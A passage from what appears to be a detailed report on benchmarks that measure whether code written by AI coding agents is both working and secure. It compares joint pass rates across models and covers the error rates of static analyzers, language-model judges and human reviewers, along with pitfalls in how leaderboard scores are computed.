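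Claude Fable 5 secured 57 of the vulnerabilities in at least one size but only 18, or 12%, in all three. Each model attempted each task once, so some of this inconsistency may be due to chance. Still, a secure answer to one version of a problem is weak evidence that the agent would handle another version securely. The table gives the functional pass rate followed by the joint pass rate for each size, in percent.

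| Code to write | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Qwen3.8-Max | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 93.3 / 22.0 | 94.0 / 20.0 | 96.7 / 22.7 | 94.7 / 24.7 | 84.0 / 22.7 | 96.7 / 18.0 |
| Files | 91.3 / 26.7 | 88.7 / 23.3 | 90.7 / 22.0 | 88.7 / 17.3 | 75.3 / 15.3 | 92.0 / 12.0 |
| Larger part of the repository | 88.7 / 26.7 | 84.7 / 30.7 | 80.7 / 21.3 | 78.0 / 22.0 | 61.3 / 16.0 | 85.3 / 19.3 |

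Every model completed fewer of the larger tasks. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the joint pass rate fell from the smallest size to the largest for three of the six models, by almost seven points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although they write that it was flat or rising for every model. That description does fit the share of working solutions that were secure, which rose for five models and barely changed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it rose from 21% to 36%.

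They suggest that an agent filling a gap tends to follow the structure of the surrounding code and may therefore repeat the original mistake, while an agent writing a whole module can choose its own design. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the Zurich finding that agents imitate insecure code nearby. Task size also affects the ranking. GLM-5.3 had the best joint pass rate on the smallest tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol had the best on the largest.

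### Why the mix of weaknesses matters

The type of weakness made a much bigger difference than the size of the task. Pooled over all six models and three sizes, the joint pass rate was 34.3% for memory safety weaknesses, where a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for its data, and 0.7% for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should keep private. Only eight vulnerabilities were of this second kind, so the exact figure could easily differ in another benchmark. Even so, only one of the six models' 144 attempts at these eight produced a secure solution, although 88.2% produced working code.

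Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the necessary information is found. A memory error usually has a local fix. In a task from libheif, an image library, the code had to follow a list of references that might be empty. Five of the six models checked for an empty list, as a careful programmer would do anyway. GPT-5.6-Sol left out the check, and the program crashed on malformed images.

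In a task from LocalAI, software for running AI models on one's own server, the agent wrote a function that fetches whatever an address points to, including files on the server. The secure version reads only files inside the folder where the models are stored. None of the six models tested added that restriction. The agent could not tell from the function's code which files a remote user should be able to read, so it would have had to think about how people would use the server and who might attack it.

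The mix of weaknesses also distorts comparisons between languages. The joint pass rate was 30.0% in C and 10.4% in PHP, but 17 of the 23 C vulnerabilities concerned memory safety, while most of the PHP ones involved injection, access control or file handling. The difference therefore doesn't show that an agent would write a given program more securely in C.

### Writing an application from nothing

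*BaxBench* (2025), by Vero, Mündler and colleagues, tests models on writing the server side of web applications from scratch. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, including a forum, a calculator and a login service, each written in 14 web frameworks.

Each specification lists the web addresses at which the application must accept requests and the answers it should give. The functional tests and attacks mostly reach the application through those addresses, so the same tests work in all six languages. An evaluator can therefore compare the same application in Python and Go, which is impossible with SusVibes. LogicStar, which developed the benchmark with ETH Zurich, writes in *Introducing BaxBench* that the aim was to measure the underlying models rather than any specific tool. In the basic test, a model writes its program in a single response, without running it.

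Scores on BaxBench are much higher than on the other two benchmarks. In a comparison in *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results, with a functional pass rate of 81% and a joint pass rate of 60%.

The researchers also tried two agents. GPT-5's joint pass rate rose from 52% in a single response to 59% in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 70% to 54% in Claude Code, although it produced slightly more working programs there. The instructions also differed. For the single response, the researchers told the models to follow good security practice, which probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70% here and 60% in the main comparison. They told the agents to write their own tests for correctness and security. The drop may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than from Claude Code.

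The 60% and LSCBench's 25.1% are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks contain different weaknesses, and even the same weakness can be much easier to avoid in one than in the other. The gap therefore doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes more secure code than the newer Claude Fable 5, or that new programs are safer than additions to old ones. In the BaxBench applications for recipes and for a product catalogue, 95.9% and 98.3% of the working programs resisted SQL injection. In LSCBench's SQL injection tasks, only 23.7% of the working solutions did, although the models were mostly newer. Models have learned the well-known safe form of a typical database query, but LSCBench's tasks come from places where real projects had vulnerabilities even though that form existed.

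Another difference tends to lower BaxBench scores. Its tests cover an average of 3.3 types of weakness per application, and a solution counts as insecure if any attack succeeds, whereas an LSCBench task concerns one known vulnerability. Because the differences affect scores in opposite directions, no simple correction can convert one benchmark's score into the other's.

### Generating new tasks automatically

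Security experts needed about three hours to create each BaxBench application with its tests. Such tasks also become less useful over time, as models improve or are trained on them. AutoBaxBuilder uses language models to produce new tasks. One of its developers also works at Snyk, a company that sells security tools.

First, GPT-5 proposes an application that would be open to attack if written carelessly, and writes the specification. Four models, including GPT-5, then write sample solutions.

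GPT-5 next writes functional tests from the specification. When a sample solution fails a test, either one could be wrong. GPT-5 therefore first repairs the solutions using only their error logs, without access to the tests, so that it cannot simply adapt a solution to a faulty test. It then uses the results from all the solutions to decide whether to change the test or the code. If no solution passes every test after these changes, the system discards the application.

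Finally, GPT-5 lists possible vulnerabilities and writes an attack for each. To check an attack, it takes a working solution and makes a second version with the vulnerability added or removed, working from a description of the vulnerability without seeing how the attack works. The system keeps the attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one. SusVibes uses the same principle, but its two versions are the code before and after developers fixed a real vulnerability.

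A new task costs less than $4 and takes about two hours of computing, plus 15 minutes for a person to check it. To assess the quality of the results, von Arx and colleagues had the system write new tests for all 28 BaxBench applications and ran them on programs already checked with the experts' tests. The two sets of functional tests agreed on 80.9% of the programs. Some of the disagreement came from problems in BaxBench, where the researchers found two incorrect tests and two ambiguous specifications.

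The generated attacks were stricter than the experts' and marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. The researchers inspected all 71 generated security tests by hand and found only one attack whose success does not reliably show that the program is vulnerable. This suggests most of the additional programs marked as insecure were in fact insecure.

The audit also found that attacks meant to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious, in both the experts' tests and the generated ones, because the specifications did not say how much traffic a program should withstand. The researchers left this type of weakness out of their main results. The generated attacks also missed 164 programs that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they did not check whether passwords were stored in readable form. When several people judged whether a test was thorough enough, they often disagreed.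 The audit is therefore better evidence that the attacks rarely raise false alarms than that they find everything they should.

The researchers then generated 40 new applications and examined six of them closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again did best, with a functional pass rate of 83% and a joint pass rate of 36%, down from a joint pass rate of 60% on BaxBench. Stricter tests, rather than harder applications, can explain 16 points of that 24-point fall, because the generated attacks alone had already reduced the model's joint pass rate on the old applications to 44%.

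The applications labelled hard were also no more difficult to get working. Claude Sonnet 4.5's functional pass rates on the easy, medium and hard applications were 81%, 84% and 83%, while its joint pass rates were 36%, 40% and 25%. The hard applications have more addresses and an average of 3.5 types of weakness, compared with 1.6 for the easy ones, so a program has more ways to fail.

A model that designs a test might also favour its own way of writing code. To check for this, the researchers generated another 40 applications using Gemini 3 Pro and three other models. The tested models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, and those that had helped create a set showed no systematic advantage on it.

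### What past mistakes say about everyday code

SusVibes and LSCBench consist of tasks that human developers once got wrong, and LSCBench's tasks also tend to involve large fixes in large projects. Many everyday requests, such as changing the layout of a page, leave far less room for a serious mistake. A joint pass rate of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of an agent's everyday output is vulnerable.

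Some accounts of these benchmarks overlook how the tasks were chosen. According to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*, which introduces the company's SusVibes leaderboard, "in realistic settings, >80% of LLM-generated code introduces security vulnerabilities". In the original study, a figure of about 80% is the share of working solutions that were insecure. The tasks came from real projects but were not a typical selection, because they were chosen for having led to vulnerabilities before.

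The selection also rules out a comparison with human programmers. The benchmarks include a task only if the original code failed its security tests. An agent that secures a quarter of the tasks has avoided some mistakes that people made, but this does not show that it is more careful than they were, because the benchmarks leave out code that people got right and the agent might have got wrong.

Such tasks are still useful. Each one involves a real mistake that developers thought worth fixing, and the reference fix proves that a secure solution is possible. A random sample of everyday requests might contain so few chances to introduce a vulnerability that good and bad tools would score almost the same. An attacker may also need only one flaw, so how an agent handles rare dangerous requests can matter more than how it handles the many harmless ones.

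But past fixes cover only vulnerabilities that somebody found, and in SusVibes only those whose fix also changed the tests. Many of the fixes are also public, so agents may have seen the answers. Newly generated tasks avoid that problem, but they cover only the weaknesses that a model wrote tests for.

Bias in task selection matters less when an evaluator compares two tools, or two versions of one tool, because both face the same tasks. It matters most when someone wants to estimate how much vulnerable code a company will ship. The tasks would then have to resemble the company's own work in the proportion of dangerous requests as well as in language and size.

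## Deciding whether the code is secure

Evaluators commonly decide whether an agent's finished code is secure by running a static analyzer, asking a language model, attacking the running program, or having an expert read the code. These methods can give very different answers about the same code. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) ran three static analyzers on programs that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written for 1,140 tasks. CodeQL found no flaw in 99% of the programs, Bandit found none in 75%, and Bearer found none in 64%.

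| Method | Main cost | Typical errors | What a reported flaw means | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | Very little per program | Misses flaws that depend on context; flags harmless code | The code matches a risky pattern | The code matches none of the tool's patterns |
| Language model as judge | At least one model query per program | False alarms; the answer can change with the question | The model classified the code as vulnerable | The model found nothing |
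| Security test | Expert time to write each test, then little per run | Misses other attacks; may demand irrelevant details | If a real attack succeeded, the code is vulnerable | These particular attacks failed |
| Human review | Expert time for every program | Reviewers overlook flaws and differ in strictness | An expert considers the code vulnerable | The expert found nothing |

Only a successful attack proves by itself that the code is vulnerable, because anyone can repeat it. The value of any other result depends on how often the method that produced it is wrong. Researchers have measured these error rates by checking one method against another that they trust more.

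### What static analyzers miss

Static analyzers differ in how deeply they examine a program, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) explain in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Bandit, a tool for Python, breaks the program into its grammatical parts and checks them for risky constructions. Semgrep compares the code with a set of patterns. CodeQL can also follow data from one function to another, for example from a web form to a database command. None of them needs test inputs, so they can check thousands of programs with little effort.

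Analyzers work best when the danger is visible in the code itself. A rule against SnakeYAML's default parser could have caught Kimi K3's mistake in the import service, but it would raise a false alarm in a project with version 2.0 of the library unless it also checked the version. And an analyzer can't determine from a general pattern which files a remote user of LocalAI should be able to read.

Lunghi and colleagues compared warnings from Semgrep and Bandit with the results of security tests on SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 Python tasks. Two older Qwen2.5 models and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote the programs. Depending on the model, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, they flagged 9 out of 215 over three runs.

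The researchers chose SecEvalPlus as an extreme case because analyzers rarely flag the kinds of weakness it contains. They chose RiskyPy as the opposite extreme because its designers kept only tasks where an analyzer had flagged a model's solution. The Python tasks from BaxBench fell in between. The table shows the results, in percent, for working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that the analyzers flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
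|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0 | 4.2 | 75.0 |
| BaxBench (Python) | 41.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 |
| RiskyPy | 45.5 | 93.8 | 47.6 |

The 93.8% for RiskyPy is less impressive than it looks because the analyzers flagged 89.6% of all the working programs there, including most of the secure ones. On BaxBench, a flagged program was slightly less likely to be insecure than a working program picked at random. The most frequent warning there was about accepting connections from outside the server's container, the isolated environment in which it runs. Semgrep has a rule against this setting, but every specification requires it.

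Dai and colleagues checked a small random sample of programs by hand. They give its size as 44, but the counts for every tool add up to 42 programs, 21 with a flaw and 21 without. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote all of them in Python after further training with SVEN, a method meant to make a model's code more secure. Besides the three analyzers, the researchers tried two language models as judges.

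| Tool | Flawed programs flagged (of 21) | Flawed programs missed | False alarms (of 21 clean programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 19 | 0 |
| Bearer | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Bandit | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 0 | 21 |

Dai and colleagues describe the analyzers' misses as 12 to 19 out of 44 samples. This understates the problem because only 21 of the samples had flaws, so the analyzers missed 57% to 90% of the flawed samples. The sample is too small for precise rates, and a newer model might make mistakes that are easier or harder to detect.

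A much larger comparison, *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), also found many misses. Reviewers read 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o and classified 39% as vulnerable. Semgrep caught only 54% of the vulnerable programs, and only 52% of its warnings were correct. Those rates imply that it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 200 secure ones. Semgrep's total of 40% flagged was close to the reviewers' 39% only because these two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

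CodeQL flagged only 20% of the programs. It caught 34% of the vulnerable ones, and 67% of its warnings were correct. Requiring both tools to flag a program raised the share of correct warnings to 76%, but reduced the share of vulnerable programs caught to 30%. In their main results, Dai and colleagues instead counted a program as secure only if none of their three analyzers flagged it. This catches more flaws but also includes the false alarms from all three.

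CyberSecEval's analyzer had looked much more accurate when Bhatt and colleagues checked it, but the tasks favored it because they were built from insecure lines it had found. A related problem arises when an evaluator scores an agent's code with the same analyzer that gave the agent warnings while it worked. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues found that such guidance significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 of their comparisons. An independent judge confirmed a significant gain in working, secure programs in only two.

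### Asking a language model

That independent judge was itself a language model. A model judge receives the code and a question, such as whether the program contains a vulnerability an attacker could exploit. Unlike a fixed pattern, it can consider the program's purpose.

The two judges in Dai and colleagues' sample were almost useless for distinguishing secure code from vulnerable code. Llama 3.3-70B classified all 42 programs as vulnerable, so it missed no vulnerable programs but did not separate them from secure ones. Qwen2.5-72B classified 38 as vulnerable. It reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its logs, although that program wrote no logs.

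Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones can do better. Lunghi and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, with those of two software engineers on 50 RiskyPy programs. The engineers agreed with each other in 33 cases, and GPT-5.1 gave the same answer in 28 of them. The improvement may not come entirely from the newer model, because the programs and questions also differed from those in the earlier study.

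The wording of the question put to a model can also matter. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a program that should redirect users only to addresses on one approved website. Its check looked reasonable, but an attacker could bypass it with an unusually written address. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and neither analyzer flagged it. When the researchers mentioned this type of risk, the model found and fixed the flaw. An evaluator testing for a known weakness can give such a hint, but someone searching for unknown flaws doesn't know which hint to give.

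### When experts disagree

Human reviewers make mistakes too, although researchers often treat their judgments as the standard for checking other methods. The two engineers in Lunghi and colleagues' study had seven and eight years of experience, and agreed on only 33 of the 50 programs. One classified 30 programs as secure and the other 17, so an evaluation that relied on just one of them would have reported that either 60% or 34% of the programs were secure.

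Most of the disagreements arose because one engineer was stricter than the other. In 15 of the 17, the stricter engineer rejected a program that the other accepted. GPT-5.1 agreed with one engineer in 74% of cases and with the other in 72%, slightly more often than the engineers agreed with each other. This suggests the model was about as strict as a typical expert, but it cannot establish whose verdicts were right.

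Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, two graduate students working under a faculty expert, agreed far more often than the two engineers did. One student read all 1,080 programs, and the other independently read 108 of them, one for each task. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the students scored 0.94 and the engineers scored 0.36.

The students probably agreed more often mainly because their question was much narrower. They checked each program for one named type of weakness, while the engineers looked for any exploitable vulnerability. The students also discussed their disagreements, which may have raised the final figure. A narrow question makes the answers more consistent, but a program that passes may still have a different flaw.

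An example from Dai and colleagues shows how hard the broader question can be. The task was to write a function that runs a backup script supplied by the caller and records the result. The researchers classified the model's solution as vulnerable because it runs the script without checking for malicious commands, and they counted CodeQL's failure to flag it as a miss. But the function's whole purpose was to run the supplied script. Whether that is dangerous depends on who can call the function, which the task did not specify.

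Human review is also too slow to repeat for every new version of an agent. It is more practical to have people check a sample and use it to estimate how often an automatic method is wrong. Lunghi and colleagues did this for their judge, but a sample of 50 programs gives only a rough estimate.

### Security tests that reject secure code

Security tests avoid many of these disagreements because they check what the program does. But many SusVibes tests send a malicious input to one function and check how it responds, so somebody had to decide in advance what counts as a safe response.

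That caused a problem in a task from Jinja, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. One of its functions turns names and values into HTML attributes, the settings inside a web page's tags. In the vulnerable version, a name containing a space could add an extra attribute, which an attacker could use to run code in a visitor's browser. The reference fix rejects such names with an error message containing "Spaces are not allowed".

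Claude Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, wrote a version that rejected a wider range of dangerous characters. It stopped the malicious input with an error about an invalid character in the name, but failed the security test because the test also required the error message to contain the words from the reference fix. Compagna considers the agent's version arguably more secure than the original fix. A test that checked only whether the function rejected the name would have accepted both.

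Compagna found 21 such tasks among the 200 in SusVibes and judged them infeasible, since an agent could pass only by guessing the wording or copying the fix. The benchmark's own checks could not reveal the problem because the reference fix uses the expected words. Compagna noticed it only when comparing several agents' results and reading what they had done.

These faulty tests cannot explain why so much working code fails on security. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had a joint pass rate of 8.4% on the other 179 tasks, or 15 solutions. Counting the same 15 out of all 200 tasks would give 7.5%. The functional pass rate was 81.0%, so the gap is more than 70 points either way. The faulty tests would matter more for a much better agent, because it could never legitimately score above 89.5% on the full set.

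Leaving out the tasks also removes seven projects and five types of weakness, including command injection, from the benchmark. Compagna suggests either finding replacement projects or revising the tests to accept any secure solution.

Tests can also be too lenient, as AutoBaxBuilder's stricter attacks on BaxBench programs showed. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a test both accepts different secure solutions and catches different insecure ones.

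### Looking for flaws outside the target

Even a perfect test for one vulnerability can't detect the others that an agent may have introduced. *SecureAgentBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines attacks with a static analyzer to look for both the targeted vulnerability and any others.

SecureAgentBench takes its 105 tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches important open-source programs for flaws by feeding them large numbers of automatically generated inputs. While SusVibes starts from the change that fixed a vulnerability, SecureAgentBench starts from the change that introduced it. The agent receives the project as it was just before that change and is asked to add the same feature the developers were adding, so it faces the situation in which they made their mistake.

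The researchers traced each vulnerability back through the project's history to find the change that introduced it, and ran an attack program on three versions of the code. The attack had to fail before the suspected change, succeed after it, and fail again after the fix. They started with 4,993 vulnerabilities and confirmed 254 this way. Further checks of the tests and requests left 105, mostly memory errors.

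Grading starts with the project's own tests, an average of 434 per task. The agent's code must pass every test that the developers' version passed. The evaluators then run the attack program, which crashes the software if the old vulnerability is present. If nothing crashes, they scan the project with Semgrep and compare the warnings with those from before the agent's changes. They put code that triggers a new warning in a separate category, "suspicious", because the warning may be a false alarm.

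More than 20% of the agents' working solutions triggered new Semgrep warnings. If Semgrep were as unreliable here as in Firouzi and Ghafari's Python sample, about half of those warnings would be wrong, though its accuracy on these mostly C and C++ projects could be quite different. Semgrep could also miss new flaws, so the true share of working solutions that introduced one could be higher or lower than the share with warnings.

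A solution counted as a success only if it passed all the checks. The best combination, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded on 15.2% of the tasks. Any false alarms would lower this score. Missed flaws would raise it, since an input that crashed the developers' code may not crash differently written code with a similar flaw. Reporting suspicious solutions separately lets readers calculate the score with and without Semgrep's verdicts.

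SecureVibeBench is a revised version of the same paper under a new name, so the two are not independent evidence, though some lists include it as a separate benchmark. It still combines attacks with Semgrep, and its best result is 23.8%.

### Reading Veracode's scores

Two widely reported measures of AI code security come from companies that sell security products or services, and both rely entirely on static analysis. The better known is from Veracode, which grades language models with the static analyzer it sells. Veracode (2025) reported flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put the average pass rate at 56%, and in October Veracode (2026) announced a rise to 62%.

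The 2026 report describes a test with 80 tasks. In each one, the model fills in the missing part of a single function using a comment that does not mention security. There are 20 tasks for each of four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's input run as code in another user's browser, and log injection lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. A model passes a task if its code compiles and Veracode's analyzer does not find the weakness.

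Veracode says it chose weaknesses that its analyzer detects very accurately, so that people would not need to review the results. This is a sensible way to limit errors, and the high error rates of other analyzers may not apply. But the report gives no measured error rate for Veracode's analyzer on these tasks. It also has no functional tests. Veracode checked a small part of the code by hand and found that programs very rarely passed the security check only because they didn't do the task.

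Dai and colleagues give a reason to check this carefully. They examined 63 cases in which PromSec, a method for making generated code more secure, had broken a working program but the result passed the analyzers. In 92% of those cases, PromSec had simply removed code. Veracode tested ordinary models without such a method, so the problem may well be rarer in its results.

Pass rates differ sharply between the four weaknesses. According to ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* (2025), the first edition had pass rates of 85.6% for cryptography and 80.4% for SQL injection, but only 13.5% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. The 2026 figures are almost the same, at 87%, 83%, 15% and 12%. A test with only the first two weaknesses would have averaged about 85%, and one with only the other two about 14%. The overall figure of 55% therefore depends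 heavily on Veracode's decision to weight all four equally.

The low scores partly reflect missing information. To avoid cross-site scripting or log injection, a programmer needs to know whether a value could come from an attacker, and a single function may not show this. Veracode attributes the failures to a limitation of the models, but its test doesn't show them the rest of the program. An agent could look up where the value comes from, though LSCBench suggests that agents often fail to use such context. Veracode notes that it tested models without the tools that agents have.

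The improvement in October 2026 could partly reflect the selection of models, which can change the average even if no individual model improved. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the 56% is the average for 11 recent models, whereas the October edition covered 18. Vonk's comparison shows almost no change for cryptography or SQL injection, and a rise from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. If each weakness still counts for a quarter of the tasks, these three account for only about one point of the six-point rise. The rest would have to come from log injection or from differences in which models the figures cover.

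Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first place in October with 73%. Veracode called this a record and gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. In a test with 80 tasks, 72% and 73% differ by at most one task.

### IOActive's automated detectors

Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks for the security consultancy IOActive. The study covers 27 configurations, including models on their own and three coding products, with 730 prompts in 27 languages. Its 72 automated detectors give each answer two points if it is secure, one if its protection is incomplete and none if it is vulnerable. The score does not measure whether the code works.

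Flood presents automated detection as a way to eliminate disagreement between reviewers. It does make the results repeatable, including any mistakes the detectors make. The report gives no error rates for the detectors, and some of the results are hard to believe without them. StarCoder2, an open model from 2024, scored 62.8%, above GPT-5.4 at 59.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude Opus 4.6. Older models may write shorter or less complete programs that give the detectors less to flag, but this can't be checked without functional tests.

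Some of the most dramatic findings rest on very few prompts. According to the report, AI-generated JavaScript database code is vulnerable to SQL injection 100% of the time, but this figure comes from a single prompt that each of 27 configurations answered once. Even the answer from the configuration with special security instructions was flagged as vulnerable. All 27 configurations may have made the same mistake, but a detector that always flagged answers to that prompt would produce the same result.

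The report also contradicts itself. It gives the average score as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8% in different places, and only 59.8% matches its ranking. The share of vulnerable Python programs is 60.5% in one table, but 43.4% and 33.7% elsewhere. It calls memory safety 100% secure, yet lists as vulnerable 61.1% of the answers in its tests for buffer overflows, which are memory errors.

The comparison between a product and its underlying model is more informative, because the same detectors graded both. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% on its own and 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app, a much larger difference than those between most of the models. That suggests the app changed the code considerably, but it doesn't show whether the app produced more programs that were both working and secure. Flood says IOActive has published the prompts, the generated code and the detectors, so other researchers could run functional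 tests and measure how often the detectors are wrong.

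## Calculating scores and their uncertainty

An evaluator calculates scores from which solutions work and which pass the security tests. The same results can produce a score of 84%, 9% or 8%, depending on what the evaluator counts and what they divide it by. Any of these scores would also change somewhat if the agent tried the same tasks again or if the benchmark contained different tasks.

### Four rates from the same results

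Suppose an agent attempts N tasks. F of its solutions pass the functional tests, S pass the security tests, and B pass both.

| Rate | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | F / N | How often the code works |
| Security-only pass rate | S / N | How often the code withstands the attacks, whether or not it works |
| Joint pass rate | B / N | How often the code is both working and secure |
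| Secure share of working solutions | B / F | How often working code is also secure |

The security-only pass rate is misleading by itself because an attempt that implements nothing can pass every security test. Wu and colleagues therefore use the joint pass rate as their main result. They also removed tasks in which a project earned credit with its code still missing, but a function that compiles and does nothing could still earn credit.

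An empty function can improve a security score based on static analysis, because the analyzer finds no flaw in it. Dai and colleagues found an example when they asked DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model, for a function that creates files containing random numbers. The model's code worked, but a caller could make it write outside the intended folder. When the researchers applied CodeGuard+, a method for steering models towards secure code, the model produced only the import lines and the function's first line.

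The names of the rates also cause confusion. "SecPass" means the joint pass rate in SusVibes but the security-only pass rate in LSCBench, so the two figures are not comparable. The published SecPass figures are shares of all tasks, although Compagna writes that SecPass is "computed over FuncPass successes", which sounds like the share of working solutions that are secure.

### The Agent Security League

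The choice of rate changes which combination of harness and model ranks first on Endor Labs' leaderboard, the Agent Security League. In April 2026, Compagna published results for 13 combinations on the 179 SusVibes tasks that remained after the exclusions. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest functional pass rate, and Codex with GPT-5.4 had the highest joint pass rate. The following table shows their results as numbers of tasks, converted from the published percentages.

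| | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 151 (84.4% of tasks) | 112 (62.6%) |
| Working and secure | 14 (7.8%) | 31 (17.3%) |
| Working but vulnerable | 137 (76.5%) | 81 (45.3%) |
| Secure share of working solutions | 9% | 28% |

Codex's working code was about three times as likely to be secure as the other tool's. But the two secure shares cover different tasks, because each counts only the tasks that the tool solved. A tool that solved only a few easy tasks could have a high secure share and still be of little use, so evaluations should also report the joint pass rate, which is the share of all tasks where the code both works and is secure.

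Compagna also reports the gap between the functional and joint pass rates, which equals the share of tasks with working but vulnerable code. A small gap may just mean that a tool rarely produces working code. Claude Code with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, about 15 points, but it produced working code for only 35 tasks, and nine of those solutions were secure. Thus 26% of its working solutions were secure, almost the same share as for Codex, which had a gap of 45 points.

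The report also concludes from Codex's joint pass rate of 17.3% that "nearly nine out of ten generated solutions" are insecure. But 67 of the 179 attempts did not produce working code, and the joint pass rate doesn't show whether the code from those attempts was secure. Among the working solutions, 72% were vulnerable.

Endor Labs has since revised these scores. In June, Compagna tightened the checks for copied answers and corrected a fault in the scoring, which had counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. For example, one solution to a task from Pillow, an image library, failed two tests, including the task's only security test, but passed because the scoring allowed three failures. The fault could also reject solutions that had passed their security tests. After the revision, Codex with GPT-5.4 had 39 secure solutions instead of 31, and Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had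 20 instead of 14.

Newer models score much higher. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports results from September for five combinations. The table compares them with some of Endor Labs' June scores, in percent.

| Harness and model | Scores from | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
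| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2 | 37.4 | 42.9 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1 | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | September | 73.7 | 32.4 | 43.9 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | June | 84.9 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | June | 62.6 | 22.4 | 35.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | June | 63.1 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 75.4 | 20.7 | 27.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 67.6 | 20.1 | 29.7 |
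| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | September | 60.3 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Cursor, Gemini 3.1 Pro | June | 73.2 | 15.1 | 20.6 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | June | 84.9 | 11.2 | 13.2 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest secure share but only the third-highest joint pass rate, because it got fewer tasks working than the two models above it.

The treatment of unfinished attempts can affect a score as much as the choice of rate. GPT-6 Astra ran out of time on 29 tasks, according to Haynes. If all 29 were among the 179 scored tasks, excluding them would raise its joint pass rate from 34.1% to 40.7%, above Claude Fable 5.1's score. Dividing by all tasks, finished or not, prevents a tool from raising its score by not finishing.

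A published score may also change without explanation. In July, *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported a functional pass rate of 70.9% and a joint pass rate of 23.5% for that combination. By September, the figures were 67.6% and 20.1%, with six fewer secure solutions. Haynes does not explain the difference. Anyone quoting a leaderboard score should therefore give its date.

### Giving credit for partly working code

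The joint pass rate treats a program that fails one functional test like a program that does nothing. Dai and colleagues consider this too strict, because a developer may need only a few minutes to finish code that is nearly right. They propose SAFE@k, which averages a score over the k programs that a model writes for a task:

$$\text{SAFE@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{secure}_i \cdot \frac{e^{\,p_i}-1}{e-1}$$

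Here secure is 1 if the checks find no vulnerability and 0 if they find one, and p is the share of functional tests that the program passes. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.85 if it passes 90% of them and 0.38 if it passes half, so the formula favours programs that are almost complete. An empty program that passes no tests scores 0.

The choice of score can change which method looks better. SecCodePLT+ is a set of 1,201 difficult tasks, of which GPT-4o fully solved fewer than 9%. On this set, PromSec, the method that often removed code, lowered GPT-4o's joint pass rate from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised its SAFE@1 score from 0.107 to 0.123.

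The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the code was more useful. An incomplete program gives the static analyzers less to flag, and the missing part may be where the vulnerability would have been. SAFE@k is therefore better suited to comparing early drafts than to deciding whether code is ready to use.

### Weighing severity and likelihood

The rates in the first table also count every vulnerability equally, whether it lets an attacker take over a server or only learn a username. *From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called Prompt Exposure that accounts for both severity and likelihood. It measures severity on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

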